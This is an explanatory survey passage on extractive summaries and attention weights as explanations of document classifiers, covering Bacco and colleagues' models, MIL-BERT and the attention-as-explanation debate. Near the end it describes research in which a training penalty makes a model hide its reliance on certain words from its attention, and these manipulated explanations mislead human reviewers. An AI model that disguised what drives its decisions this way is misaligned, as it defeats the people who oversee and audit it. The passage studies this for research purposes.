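# Extractive summaries as explanations of document classifiers, and their agreement with evidence chosen by people

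## What it means to explain a classification with sentences from the document

A document classifier is a computer model that takes a whole text as input and assigns one or more labels to it. A film review comes out as positive or negative, a web page as fit or unfit to carry advertising, a court case as "violation" or "no violation". The label alone gives a reader little to check, especially when the document runs to forty pages. One common remedy is to print a few sentences from the document next to the label, word for word, as the explanation of it. Such a set of sentences is an extract, or extractive summary. (An abstractive summary consists of new sentences instead.)

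Sentences quoted from the document are appealing as explanations because anyone who can follow the document can follow them, and a quotation can't garble the text the way a paraphrase can. Whether they account for the label is harder to answer, and depends a good deal on what "account for" means.

### From text to label

A classifier represents a document as numbers and uses them to compute a score for each possible label. Older classifiers count how often each word in a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more appears in the document. The classifier then outputs the label with the highest score. If there are only two labels, it often computes a single score and compares it with a threshold. If a document can have many labels at once, such as diagnosis codes on a hospital record, each label has its own threshold. Explaining a classification therefore means explaining why a particular score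 was as high as it was.

Most of the classifiers in recent research are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which replaces every token's vector with a mixture of the vectors of all the tokens. The proportions of that mixture are the attention weights. For each token, the network computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight of token j for token i is exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The new vector for token i is the sum of the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight. Because the weights are positive and add up to one, they can look like a record of how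 much each token counted. After the last layer, a small final layer turns a vector for the whole text into label scores. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of tokens, so many transformers accept only a few hundred tokens at a time, and developers cut longer documents short or feed them in piece by piece.

### General summary, decision extract, human evidence

A reader shown three sentences under a label cannot tell from their appearance who or what chose them, or for what purpose. Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, give the example of a doctor who must judge a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer from many medical notes. A general summary covers the main content of the notes without regard to any decision, so it may well include a knee injury. A decision extract contains the sentences that moved the classifier's score for cancer risk. Human evidence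 is what a person would cite for the label. For example, a physician might mark the lines about weight loss and newly diagnosed diabetes.

The sentence about the knee injury belongs in the general summary. It would also belong in the decision extract if the classifier had learned, from some quirk of its training records, to associate knee complaints with low cancer risk. A doctor who found it there would learn something important about the classifier rather than about cancer.

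Hsu and Tan also measured how much a general summary can differ from a decision extract. They trained a model to read the text of a restaurant's first ten Yelp reviews and predict its average rating after 50. Then they replaced the ten reviews with short summaries and measured how much the prediction changed. With sentences from PreSumm, a general-purpose extractive summariser, the mean squared difference from the full-text prediction was 0.339, barely better than the 0.356 for sentences picked at random. For sentences that Hsu and Tan chose by taking the model's prediction into account, it was 0.0005.

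Hsu and Tan write that they ask only whether the chosen sentences lead to the same decision, not whether the model actually uses them. An extract that reproduces the decision does not necessarily contain what the model relied on, since quite different sentences may yield the same score.

The evidence people mark in a document can also differ from the sentences extracted to explain a classifier's decision. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) includes a European Court of Human Rights case about proceedings in Hungary for the return of children to Spain. A legal expert marked the history of the marriage, a Hungarian court's 2017 order to return the children, and the rulings that confirmed it. One automatic extract from the same case contains the opening statement of what the case concerns, a later suspension by the Constitutional Court, and a sentence that breaks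 off just after a date. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) cite earlier findings that a model given only the human evidence doesn't necessarily make the same prediction as it does from the full text. They take this as a reason not to treat human evidence as the correct account of what a model used. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reported that human evidence is unlikely to help a model classify a document correctly, even when it scores as highly informative for that model.

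Researchers add to the confusion by using "rationales" for both the evidence people choose and the text a machine extracts. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue against the term because it credits the machine's selection with human intent. They suggest that a reader who sees highlighted text may suppose that the model summarised the document before deciding, or that it is justifying a decision it had already made, though it may have done neither.

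### Plausible and faithful explanations

An extract can be judged on its plausibility and its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people find convincing or would have chosen themselves. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many researchers conflate the two or don't state which they are measuring.

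An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model might label this review negative because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews, but display "disappointed" because its developers trained its word selector to imitate human choices. The displayed word would be plausible but unfaithful, and a reader would accept it without suspecting that the model had relied on "Iran".

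An explanation can also be faithful to the classifier before it seems plausible to a person. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost asked why a real classifier had labelled a certain web page as adult content, and the explanation included the word "welcome". Although this looked like a mistake, the label changed when they deleted "welcome" along with five other words, and it did not change if any of the six stayed in, so "welcome" had contributed. On reflection, they saw that some adult sites open by welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age. It took someone with knowledge of the business to see why the explanation was plausible.

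How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on how the explanation is used. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. For that judge, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They add that human opinion can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, and would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness.

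Many extracts are post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the model has made its decision. Other extracts are built into the model, as in select-then-predict models, which first choose an extract and then classify from the extract alone. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes built-in extraction as aimed at what people can read, and post-hoc methods as aimed more often at mathematical measures of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the faithfulness of built-in extracts needs testing and can't be assumed from the design, and the imaginary model in the Iran example is itself a select-then-predict model.

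### Where the idea came from

*A Sentimental Education*, a 2004 paper by Pang and Lee on the sentiment of film reviews, is an early precedent. It kept only the subjective sentences of a review and gave a classifier this extract in place of the full text. In the best case the classifier became more accurate, and otherwise its accuracy was indistinguishable from its accuracy on the full review. The extracts were meant to improve classification, though the paper also describes them as effective summaries of a review's sentiment.

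Human evidence also began as training material. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight the reasons for a film review's label. For a negative review, the guidelines asked for "words and phrases that would tell someone not to see the movie". From each review x they made contrast copies v, each with one highlighted passage deleted, and trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than the copy. For a linear classifier with weights w and a positive review, the condition is w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where μ is the desired margin. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and for most annotators highlighting took about twice as long as labelling alone. The guidelines also told annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything. This was sensible for training, but it causes a problem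 when the markings are later used as an answer key, because an unmarked sentence may still be relevant.

Martens and Provost had explanation itself in mind. Advertisers wanted to keep their advertisements off objectionable pages, and the people running the system had to be able to tell a customer why it had blocked a particular page. Importance scores for thousands of words would not show which combination of words had led to the label. They proposed a minimal set instead. Take a document D that the classifier C puts in class c. A set of words E explains the classification if

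1. every word in E occurs in D,
2. C(D \ E) ≠ c, where D \ E is the document with all occurrences of those words deleted, and
3. no smaller set within E also changes the class.

The resulting explanations were often about a dozen words long. The definition also works for sentences, and a document may have more than one such set. However, the label must depend on something present in the document. A page usually gets the default label "not objectionable" because it contains no evidence of anything objectionable, so there is nothing to extract. Martens and Provost set that case aside as a different problem.

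Explanations made of whole sentences came with neural networks. The classifier in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) estimates the probability that a person would mark each sentence as evidence for a label. It multiplies each sentence's vector by that probability and sums the results into a vector for the document. Zhang and colleagues note that the sentences with the highest probabilities can be shown with the prediction as its explanation. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) compares this design with a variant that learns its sentence weights by attention, without evidence marked by people.

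In 2021 Bacco, Cimino and colleagues, in *Extractive Summarization for Explainable Sentiment Analysis using Transformers*, proposed explaining a classification with a summary made of sentences selected from the document. They built two classifiers of film reviews, one that ranks sentences by each sentence's sentiment score and one that ranks them by attention weights. To their knowledge, this was the first such attempt in document classification.

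That claim is true only if read narrowly. A year earlier, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) had framed explanation as a summarisation task in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*. Their system takes a political claim and a fact-checker's long report on it, assigns one of six labels from "true" to "pants-on-fire", and extracts four sentences from the report as the explanation. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (2020) also treated explanation as summarisation, but added an abstractive step for readers without medical knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had already paired a label with its supporting sentences in 2016. Bacco and colleagues seem to have added the application to sentiment and a set of human summaries for comparison. A survey by Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2024), *Explainability Meets Text Summarization*, groups Bacco and colleagues' work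 with the fact-checking systems as uses of summarisation for explanation.

### Why sentences, and what they cost

Much of the software for explaining text classifiers highlights single words. Bacco and colleagues object that the highlighted fragments don't form readable text. In an example from *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020), a word-based method correctly picked out "worst" in a negative film review, but a reader needs the surrounding sentence to see that the word described the villain and not the screenplay or story.

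Another reason to use sentences, probably a stronger one, is technical. Many post-hoc methods delete parts of the text at random and measure how the score changes. Deleting scattered words leaves broken text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the resulting scores may reveal little about how it handles normal documents. Rychener and colleagues took 10,000 Wikipedia passages, computed a transformer's vectors for them, and deleted either one sentence or the same number of random words. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, word deletion moved the vectors 8.6 units from the originals and sentence deletion moved them 4.1. Using sentences also leaves far fewer combinations to try. A passage in their data averaged 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, which gives about 10⁴¹ possible deletions by word and about 34 by sentence. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box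 Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) still cites the problem of broken text, adapting a well-known word-deletion method to sentences because deleting tokens corrupts the syntax.

The evidence that sentences make more stable or more helpful explanations is more mixed. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) trained the same classifier twice from different random starting points and compared the explanations for identical film reviews. The top quarter of sentences was the same for both models in 53% of cases, while the top quarter of words was never the same. This is partly because two lists of two or three sentences are far more likely to match than two lists of fifty words. On Wikipedia articles, words were more stable than sentences for all four models they tried.

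Zafar and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label texts with highlighted words, with highlighted sentences, or with no highlights.

| Correct labels | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Wikipedia articles (promotional or neutral) | 62% | 61% | 65% |

People did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words both times, but neither difference passed the significance threshold that Zafar and colleagues had set. On the film reviews, people did best with no highlights.

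Sentences have drawbacks too. Rychener and colleagues concede that words are easier to take in at a glance and may be the better unit for texts as short as a tweet. And when a sentence contains several things that could have moved the score, extracting it doesn't show which one did. The invented review about Iran is a single sentence, so an extract from it would include both "Iran" and "disappointed", and most readers would assume that "disappointed" had produced the negative label.

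## Ranking sentences by their own classification scores

The most direct way to explain a label with sentences is to have the classifier score each sentence separately and average the scores. The same scores can then rank the sentences. Bacco, Cimino and colleagues (2021) describe such a classifier in full in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis*. The Sentence Classification Combiner (SCC) is the simpler of their two models for film reviews.

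### From sentence scores to a label

SCC splits a review into sentences and keeps at most 15 of them, each cut to at most 32 tokens. RoBERTa, a transformer that its developers had already trained on a large body of general text, converts each sentence into a vector without access to the other sentences. A final layer turns the vector into two probabilities, one for "positive" and one for "negative", which add up to one. If pᵢ is the positive probability of sentence i and the review has n sentences, the positive score of the review is

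P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

and the review comes out as positive if P is above 0.5. SCC then ranks the sentences by their probability for the winning label and presents the top few as the explanation.

Three quarters of the training reviews have at most 15 sentences, and three quarters of the training sentences fit into 32 tokens. Text beyond those limits cannot affect SCC's label, so the label may not reflect a verdict in the last line of a long review.

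SCC correctly classified 93.51% of the 25,000 test reviews from the film site IMDB. The other model, which lets sentences influence one another through attention, reached 92.77% at best, so judging sentences in isolation did not reduce accuracy on this task. The choice of reviews probably helped, because the dataset includes only those rated 4 or below or 7 or above out of 10, which leaves out reviews where praise and complaint nearly balance.

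### Sentences that inherit the label of their review

Bacco and colleagues trained the transformer to classify single sentences and added the averaging step only for testing. They don't say how they labeled the training sentences. The IMDB dataset has labels only for whole reviews, so they almost certainly gave each sentence the label of its review.

Many inherited labels are wrong. A positive review can contain complaints, and a good part of most film reviews expresses no opinion. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Noisy Labels for Sentence-level Sentiment Classification*, measured how much these errors reduce accuracy. They took about 27,000 sentences from 2,000 film reviews, gave each one its review's label, and trained a convolutional network (an older type of neural network) on them. Its accuracy was 66.7% on a separate set of correctly labelled sentences. Training on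 clean labels gave an accuracy of around 80%, with less than a third as many film sentences. Inherited labels did less harm for restaurant reviews, where the same kind of network reached 83.3%, perhaps because those reviews contain no plot summary.

A classifier trained on inherited labels learns to estimate how often similar sentences come from positive reviews. For "The acting is superb", that is nearly the same as how positive the sentence is. But a sentence that only names a much-loved director might score 0.8 without containing any praise. Such errors affect the extract more than the predicted label. Averaging the scores of 15 sentences cancels out many of the errors in the label, but the extract consists of the sentences with the most extreme scores, including any that are extreme by mistake.

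### Five sentences and their average

Suppose a review has five sentences whose scores for the positive class are 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.35. Their average is 0.58, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the review is classified as positive. A sentence with score pᵢ shifts the review towards or away from "positive" by (pᵢ − 0.5)/5.

| Sentence | Positive score | Push towards "positive" |
|---|---|---|
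| 1 | 0.95 | +0.09 |
| 2 | 0.90 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| Whole review | 0.58 (average) | +0.08 (sum) |

The pushes add up to exactly 0.08, the distance between the review's score and the tipping point. Deleting a sentence in SCC leaves the other scores unchanged, whereas in a transformer that reads the whole review at once it changes the vectors of all the other sentences, so their contributions can't be added up so simply. Without sentences 1 and 2, the average drops by 0.23 to 0.35 and the label flips to negative. Researchers call this drop the comprehensiveness of the extract. Deleting sentence 1 alone is enough to flip the label, since the other four average just under 0.49. Sentence 1 is therefore an explanation by itself under Martens and Provost's definition of a minimal set.

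So the extract is faithful in that its two sentences did decide the label, and the size of their contribution is known. But it is still misleading, because a reader who sees only sentences 1 and 2 will imagine a glowing review, when the other three sentences lean negative and the decision was fairly close. A review whose five sentences all scored above 0.9 could produce the same extract.

An obvious remedy is to show the strongest sentences for each side, ideally with the overall score. *Deep Multi-Instance Transfer Learning* (2014) describes a way to extract the most positive and most negative sentences from a review. *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis* (Angelidis and Lapata, 2017) gives the example of a restaurant review with two stars out of five. The two-sided summary lists the good burger and "divine" milkshake, then the horrible drive-through and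 the half-hour wait.

Angelidis and Lapata also split sentences into clauses, so that "I didn't enjoy most of them" and "but the burger was brilliant" are scored separately. Crowd workers who compared the two kinds of summary chose the clause-based one as more informative in 55% of judgements and the sentence-based one in 36%. They preferred the sentence-based summaries for coherence, by 70% to 24%.

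### Learning from the label of the whole document

If SCC's sentences did inherit their labels, its training treated each review's label as correct for every sentence in it. Multiple-instance learning avoids this assumption. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), a single label belongs to a "bag" of instances. Here the bag is a document and the instances are its sentences or passages. The model scores each instance and combines the scores into one for the bag, and training corrects the model only when the bag's score is wrong. An uninformative sentence in a positive review can therefore keep a neutral score, as long as the review's overall score is right.

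There are several ways to combine the scores. *Using Multiple Instance Learning for Explainable Solar Flare Prediction* (2022) contrasts two of them, for bags of light spectra from the sun. If the bag's score is the maximum, a single strong instance is enough for a positive label. If it is the average, the label takes a few strong instances or many weaker ones. A third formula covers the ground between them:

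P = (1/r) · log[(exp(r·p₁) + … + exp(r·pₙ)) / n]

This is close to the average when r is near zero and approaches the maximum as r grows.

Under the maximum rule, an extract can contain every sentence that contributed to the scores and still omit one that would have led to the same label without them. The five-sentence review gets a positive score of 0.95 from sentence 1 and a negative score of 0.70 from sentence 3, so it is still classified as positive. Sentence 2 no longer contributes, but if sentence 1 were removed, sentence 2 would set the positive score at 0.90 and the label would stay the same.

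Angelidis and Lapata consider plain averaging crude, because not every part of a document says much about its sentiment. Their model multiplies each sentence's class probabilities by a learned weight before adding them up. To test the sentence scores, they had people mark 1,029 sentences from 97 IMDB reviews as positive, negative or neutral. They measured agreement by macro-F1. (F1 combines two things for one class: how many of the model's picks are right and how many of the true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average over the classes.)

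| Source of the sentence labels | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Label predicted for the whole review, copied to each sentence | 48 |
| Sentence scores, model trained with plain averaging | 46 |
| Sentence scores, model trained with learned weights | 60 |
| The same, with each score also multiplied by its weight | 64 |
| Network trained directly on the marked sentences | 58 |

A model trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled reviews can thus score sentences at least as well as one trained on about a thousand labelled sentences. Plain averaging removed that advantage. This is a reason for caution about SCC's sentence scores, but it doesn't test them, because RoBERTa is a much stronger model than the networks Angelidis and Lapata used.

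### MIL-BERT

*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) applies the maximum rule to very long texts. The method cuts a document into overlapping passages, usually 256 tokens long, each starting 64 tokens after the start of the previous one. RoBERTa converts each passage into a vector. A selector then scores the vectors and picks a few passages, and only these determine the label.

The selector comes in two versions. For each class, the shared selector picks the highest-scoring passage and uses its score as the class's score for the whole document, so selection and classification use the same weights. The tree selector works more like a series of yes-or-no questions. It finds the passage with the most extreme score on the first question, and the sign of that score determines which question comes next. Cadigan and colleagues used this version to predict celebrities' birth years from their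 tweets, and one of the questions roughly separated authors born before 1970 from those born later. The questions don't correspond to classes, so a passage chosen this way is harder to present as evidence for a particular label.

Long documents are usually hard to train on because a neural network has to store its intermediate results for every passage to work out how to adjust its weights. Under the maximum rule, most of that storage is unnecessary, since passages that aren't selected don't affect the adjustment. MIL-BERT therefore runs twice. The first run goes through all the passages without storing intermediate results and records which ones are selected. The second run processes only the selected passages and stores the results needed for the adjustment. This works only if the selector would choose the same passages both times.

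Memory use then depends on the number of selected passages, while computing time still grows with the length of the text. Without the trick, the method needed six times as much memory to handle just 48 passages. With it, Cadigan and colleagues could train on collections of tweets as long as 882,343 tokens, or nearly 14,000 overlapping passages.

The "explanatory guarantee" in the paper's full title follows from this design, because with the shared selector only the selected passages contribute to the score. Most extracts lack this guarantee. The design also helps with the case that Martens and Provost set aside, where a document gets a default label because it contains nothing objectionable. If a story gets no warning for violence, the system can still show its highest-scoring passage for violence, and a reader who finds that passage harmless knows that every other passage scored lower.

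The guarantee doesn't cover why a passage scored high. A 256-token passage contains several sentences, any of which might be responsible. Cadigan and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, an attribution method that assigns each word a number based on how the score responds as the word's vector changes from a neutral starting point to its actual value. In a passage selected as left-leaning, the phrase "fossil fuel industry" had a large influence. But this method has the same uncertainties as other post-hoc explanations, and its numbers measure influence on the selector's score rather than on the final classification.

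### A good score for the outlet, a poor one for the article

A selected passage is also less informative if the model is bad at judging passages. Cadigan and colleagues tested this with political bias in the news. They trained MIL-BERT on 817 news outlets, each represented by a handful of articles and labelled left, centre or right. On new outlets, it achieved a macro-F1 of 0.87 (on a scale from 0 to 1). When the same model classified single articles, its macro-F1 fell to 0.39, compared with about 0.31 for random guessing on those articles.

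Some of the gap may come from the data. According to *Overview of the CLEF-2023 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Political Bias* (Da San Martino, Alam and colleagues, 2023), the outlet labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check and the article labels from AllSides. Right-leaning outlets also make up almost half of the outlet test set, while right-leaning articles make up only an eighth of the article test set. However, a system trained on labelled articles did better than MIL-BERT at classifying articles, with an average error of 0.27 steps against 0.69 on a scale where left and right are two steps apart.

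The method itself probably explains much of the rest. For an outlet, MIL-BERT can search more than a hundred passages for the three strongest per class and average their scores. A single article in this data is only about 100 tokens long, so there are no passages to choose from. Training also adjusts the model only through the selected passages, so it learns little from ordinary ones. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* cites earlier work that also found low accuracy for single instances. A passage in the extract can therefore be a true source of an outlet's "left" score and still be poor evidence that the passage itself is left-leaning.

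The result was better for trigger warnings in fiction. MIL-BERT, trained only on labels for whole stories, classified single passages correctly 70.9% of the time, averaged over seven warnings such as violence and racism. The figure for a classifier trained on labelled passages was 69.9%. One difference may be that a violent passage is violent whatever story it comes from, while an outlet's leaning can show in its choice of topics over many articles. Cadigan and colleagues consider their method best suited to labels that can be determined from a few excerpts. It did better than all earlier systems at predicting celebrities' gender and occupation from tweets, but worse than some at predicting age and fame.

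### When the meaning lies in the sentence before

Scoring sentences one at a time fails when a sentence takes its meaning from its neighbours. Bacco and colleagues give an example from a negative review, where one sentence urges readers to stay away from the movie and the next reads "You'll be glad you did." The second sentence reinforces the warning here, but it would reinforce praise if it followed "see this movie". SCC has to give it the same score in both cases. If the sentence appears more often in recommendations, as it probably does, SCC will count it as praise and pull the negative review towards "positive". The exact accounting of the five-sentence example would then report the sentence's contribution correctly, even though that contribution rests on a misreading.

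SCC's accuracy suggests that this doesn't matter much for most film reviews, because they have enough self-contained sentences. People judged about one in nine sentences in its extracts from the test reviews to be neutral when read alone, and many of these described the plot. Sentences like "You'll be glad you did" appeared mainly in the extracts of the attention-based model, which processed them in context and could select them for reasons that a reader of the extract can't see.

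Longer passages avoid part of the problem. With MIL-BERT's usual settings, any stretch of up to 192 tokens falls entirely within at least one passage, so the two sentences about avoiding the movie would stay together. But the extract is less precise, and the method still can't connect a remark on page 2 with its qualification on page 30. Bacco and colleagues expected SCC to lose its lead on tasks that depend less on the wording of individual sentences, where they thought the model that relates sentences to one another through attention might do better.

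## Ranking sentences by attention weights

SCC scores each sentence separately. The other film-review model by Bacco and colleagues, the Explainable Hierarchical Transformer (ExHiT), lets the sentences of a review influence one another before it computes a label, so the label is not a simple average of sentence scores. Bacco and colleagues therefore ranked the sentences by their attention weights, although researchers had disagreed since 2019 about whether such weights explain anything.

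### Two transformers in a row

ExHiT cuts a review into sentences with the same limits as SCC and then works in four steps.

1. As in SCC, RoBERTa turns each sentence into a separate vector, rᵢ. If the review has fewer than the maximum of 15 sentences, empty ones fill the remaining places.
2. A second, much smaller transformer replaces each rᵢ with a new vector cᵢ = f(r₁, …, r₁₅), which depends on all the sentences.
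3. A merging step U combines the new vectors into one vector for the review, d = U(c₁, …, c₁₅).
4. A final layer turns d into the probabilities of the two labels.

Bacco and colleagues trained the whole chain on the labels of whole reviews, so they didn't have to give each sentence the label of its review. They tried four ways of merging the vectors, and the choice made little difference to accuracy. Joining the vectors end to end gave 92.59%, averaging them gave 92.35%, averaging only the non-empty ones gave 92.77%, and using a BiLSTM (an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step in both directions) gave 92.34%.

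Large transformers compute many sets of attention weights in parallel in every layer, one for each "head". The second transformer in ExHiT has only two layers with one head each, which leaves two 15-by-15 grids of weights to inspect. If αᵢⱼ is the weight of sentence j in the new vector for sentence i, the score of sentence j is the average attention it receives:

aⱼ = (α₁ⱼ + α₂ⱼ + … + α₁₅ⱼ) / 15

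Each sentence is scored by the attention it receives, and the sentences with the highest scores become the explanation. The attention a sentence gives can't be used for ranking, because those weights add up to one for every sentence. Bacco and colleagues mostly reported the ranking from the first layer, since it usually matched people's choices slightly better than the ranking from the second. This agreement makes the first-layer ranking more plausible to people, but it isn't evidence that the ranking reflects the classifier's decision more faithfully.

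In its basic form, the second transformer doesn't receive the order of the sentences. If the merging step is plain averaging, shuffling a review's sentences would leave its label unchanged. ExHiT's label could then depend on "You'll be glad you did" appearing in the same review as a warning, but not on its coming right after the warning. Adding position information to the version that joins the vectors end to end didn't improve accuracy, which fell from 92.59% to 92.37%.

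### From weight to label

An attention weight in ExHiT, unlike a sentence score in SCC, only multiplies a vector, and its effect on the label depends on what that vector contains. Suppose a simpler classifier applies attention once and computes its score as the sum of αⱼ·uⱼ, where αⱼ is the attention weight of sentence j and uⱼ is the final layer's output for that sentence. The label is "positive" if the score is above zero. The last column of this invented example shows the score after deleting a sentence and rescaling the other weights to add up to one.

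| Sentence | Attention αⱼ | Read-out uⱼ | Contribution | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0.73 |

The full score is 0.56, so the label is "positive". Sentence A has the highest attention weight, but only removing sentence B changes the label. Attention weights also have no sign, so a sentence can rank high even when it is evidence against the label.

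Attention weights are less directly connected to the label in ExHiT than in SCC. Two layers mix the sentence vectors before the model merges them, and a standard transformer layer also adds each sentence's old vector to its new mixture. Information from a sentence can therefore reach the final layer even when the other sentences give it hardly any attention. ExHiT's ranking may still be right, but only experiments can show how it is connected to the label, whereas in SCC the connection follows from the arithmetic.

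### Empty sentences near the top

Attention weights can rank a sentence highly even when it has no content. In a 13-sentence review examined by Bacco and colleagues, the two empty sentences added as padding ranked fourth and fifth out of 15. RoBERTa produces the same vector for every empty sentence, so the first attention layer could learn nothing from them except how short the review was.

A mask fixed the problem by excluding empty filler sentences when the second transformer computes its weights. The two fillers dropped to the bottom of the ranking, and the order of the real sentences changed too. One that begins "The plot synopsis sounds kinky" rose from last to third. Deleting the fillers from the finished ranking, as Bacco and colleagues did when they compared extracts with human choices, could not have reordered the real sentences. Leaving the fillers out of the merging step doesn't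 help either, because the second transformer has already mixed them in by then.

The mask brought the ranking much closer to what people chose, but accuracy was almost the same without it (92.59%) as with it (92.51%), so the fault could not be seen in the accuracy figures. Bacco and colleagues suspect that the unmasked model had learned to use other information in the text, which people find harder to interpret. If so, its strange ranking may have accurately reflected an unusual way of classifying documents. The masked model was trained separately, so its more sensible extracts don't show that the earlier ones were unfaithful.

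### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested classifiers that run a BiLSTM over the words of a text and then apply attention to the BiLSTM's outputs. They compared each word's attention with two other measures of its importance, the gradient (how fast the classifier's output changes as the input changes) and the change in the classifier's output when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with the deletions. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the average τ with the gradients rose to about 0.65.

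Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and looked for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found very different weights that met this limit. In one negative review, the original attention fell mainly on "waste", but an alternative that fell on "was" gave the same output. Shuffling the weights also often made little difference. The main exception was diabetes diagnosis, where shuffling changed the output considerably, probably because a few telltale words are enough to decide the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace concede that neither gradients nor deletions provide a correct answer against which to measure attention.

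Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights for each review separately, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete model to imitate the original predictions while placing its attention elsewhere. This worked, though the weights moved less than in the review-by-review search. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original. They then gave its attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without context. This network reached an F1 of 0.700 with the imitator's weights, compared with 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights for all words.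 The original weights thus contain information about which words matter for sentiment. However, their usefulness to a second network doesn't show that the first one relied on the words they highlight.

Another of their tests, which set all attention weights equal, is a bigger problem for ExHiT, because F1 on IMDB fell only from 0.902 to 0.879. The loss was even smaller on two news datasets, which they dropped from the later tests on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) also found that equal weights hardly affect IMDB classification. It warned against applying the negative findings to tasks such as translation, but that warning doesn't cover classifying film reviews. SCC is more accurate than ExHiT without any attention between sentences, so the weights that ExHiT's explanations come from don't seem to be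 needed for this task.

Serrano and Smith (2019) ran the experiments closest to ExHiT in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, because some of their classifiers apply attention to whole sentences. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the label changed. Removing the top sentence usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the label stayed the same. Repetition may be part of the reason, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to identify the topic.

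They then removed items in order of attention until the label flipped, and did the same with a ranking by gradient. (In the example above, the gradient ranking would order items by read-out and put B first.) When the network mixed information between neighbouring words or sentences before applying attention, removing items by gradient flipped the label first at least 1.6 times as often as removing them by attention. Without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for separately processed words. Once a network has mixed information across positions, the weight on one position is less informative about the text that was originally there.

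Both studies used attention as the last step before classification, mostly on top of older networks, so their results don't apply directly to ExHiT's second transformer. Bacco and colleagues did not report their own removal test.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can train a model to give very little attention to words it still relies on. During training they added a penalty of −λ·log(1 − A), where A is the share of attention on words that the model is supposed to ignore and λ sets the penalty's strength. In one test, each text was a sentence from a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. The transformer BERT normally gave the review sentence 59% of its attention, averaged over heads. With the penalty, this fell below 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at about 91%. Without the review sentence,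 accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, so BERT must still have been using that sentence.

Experiments with simpler networks showed how this can happen. A BiLSTM copied information from the forbidden words into the vectors of neighbouring words. A network that could not do this enlarged the forbidden words' vectors to offset their small weights. Manipulated attention also misled people in a test where three graduate students looked at biographies that a model had sorted into surgeons and other physicians, partly by gender. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when ordinary attention was highlighted, but none when manipulated attention was highlighted, although the model still depended on gender.

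An honest developer wouldn't add such a penalty, and on the film reviews the simpler networks lost much of their accuracy with it. So these results are weak evidence of how misleading attention is after ordinary training. But they do show that a sentence can affect the label even when it gets almost no attention.

### Longer documents

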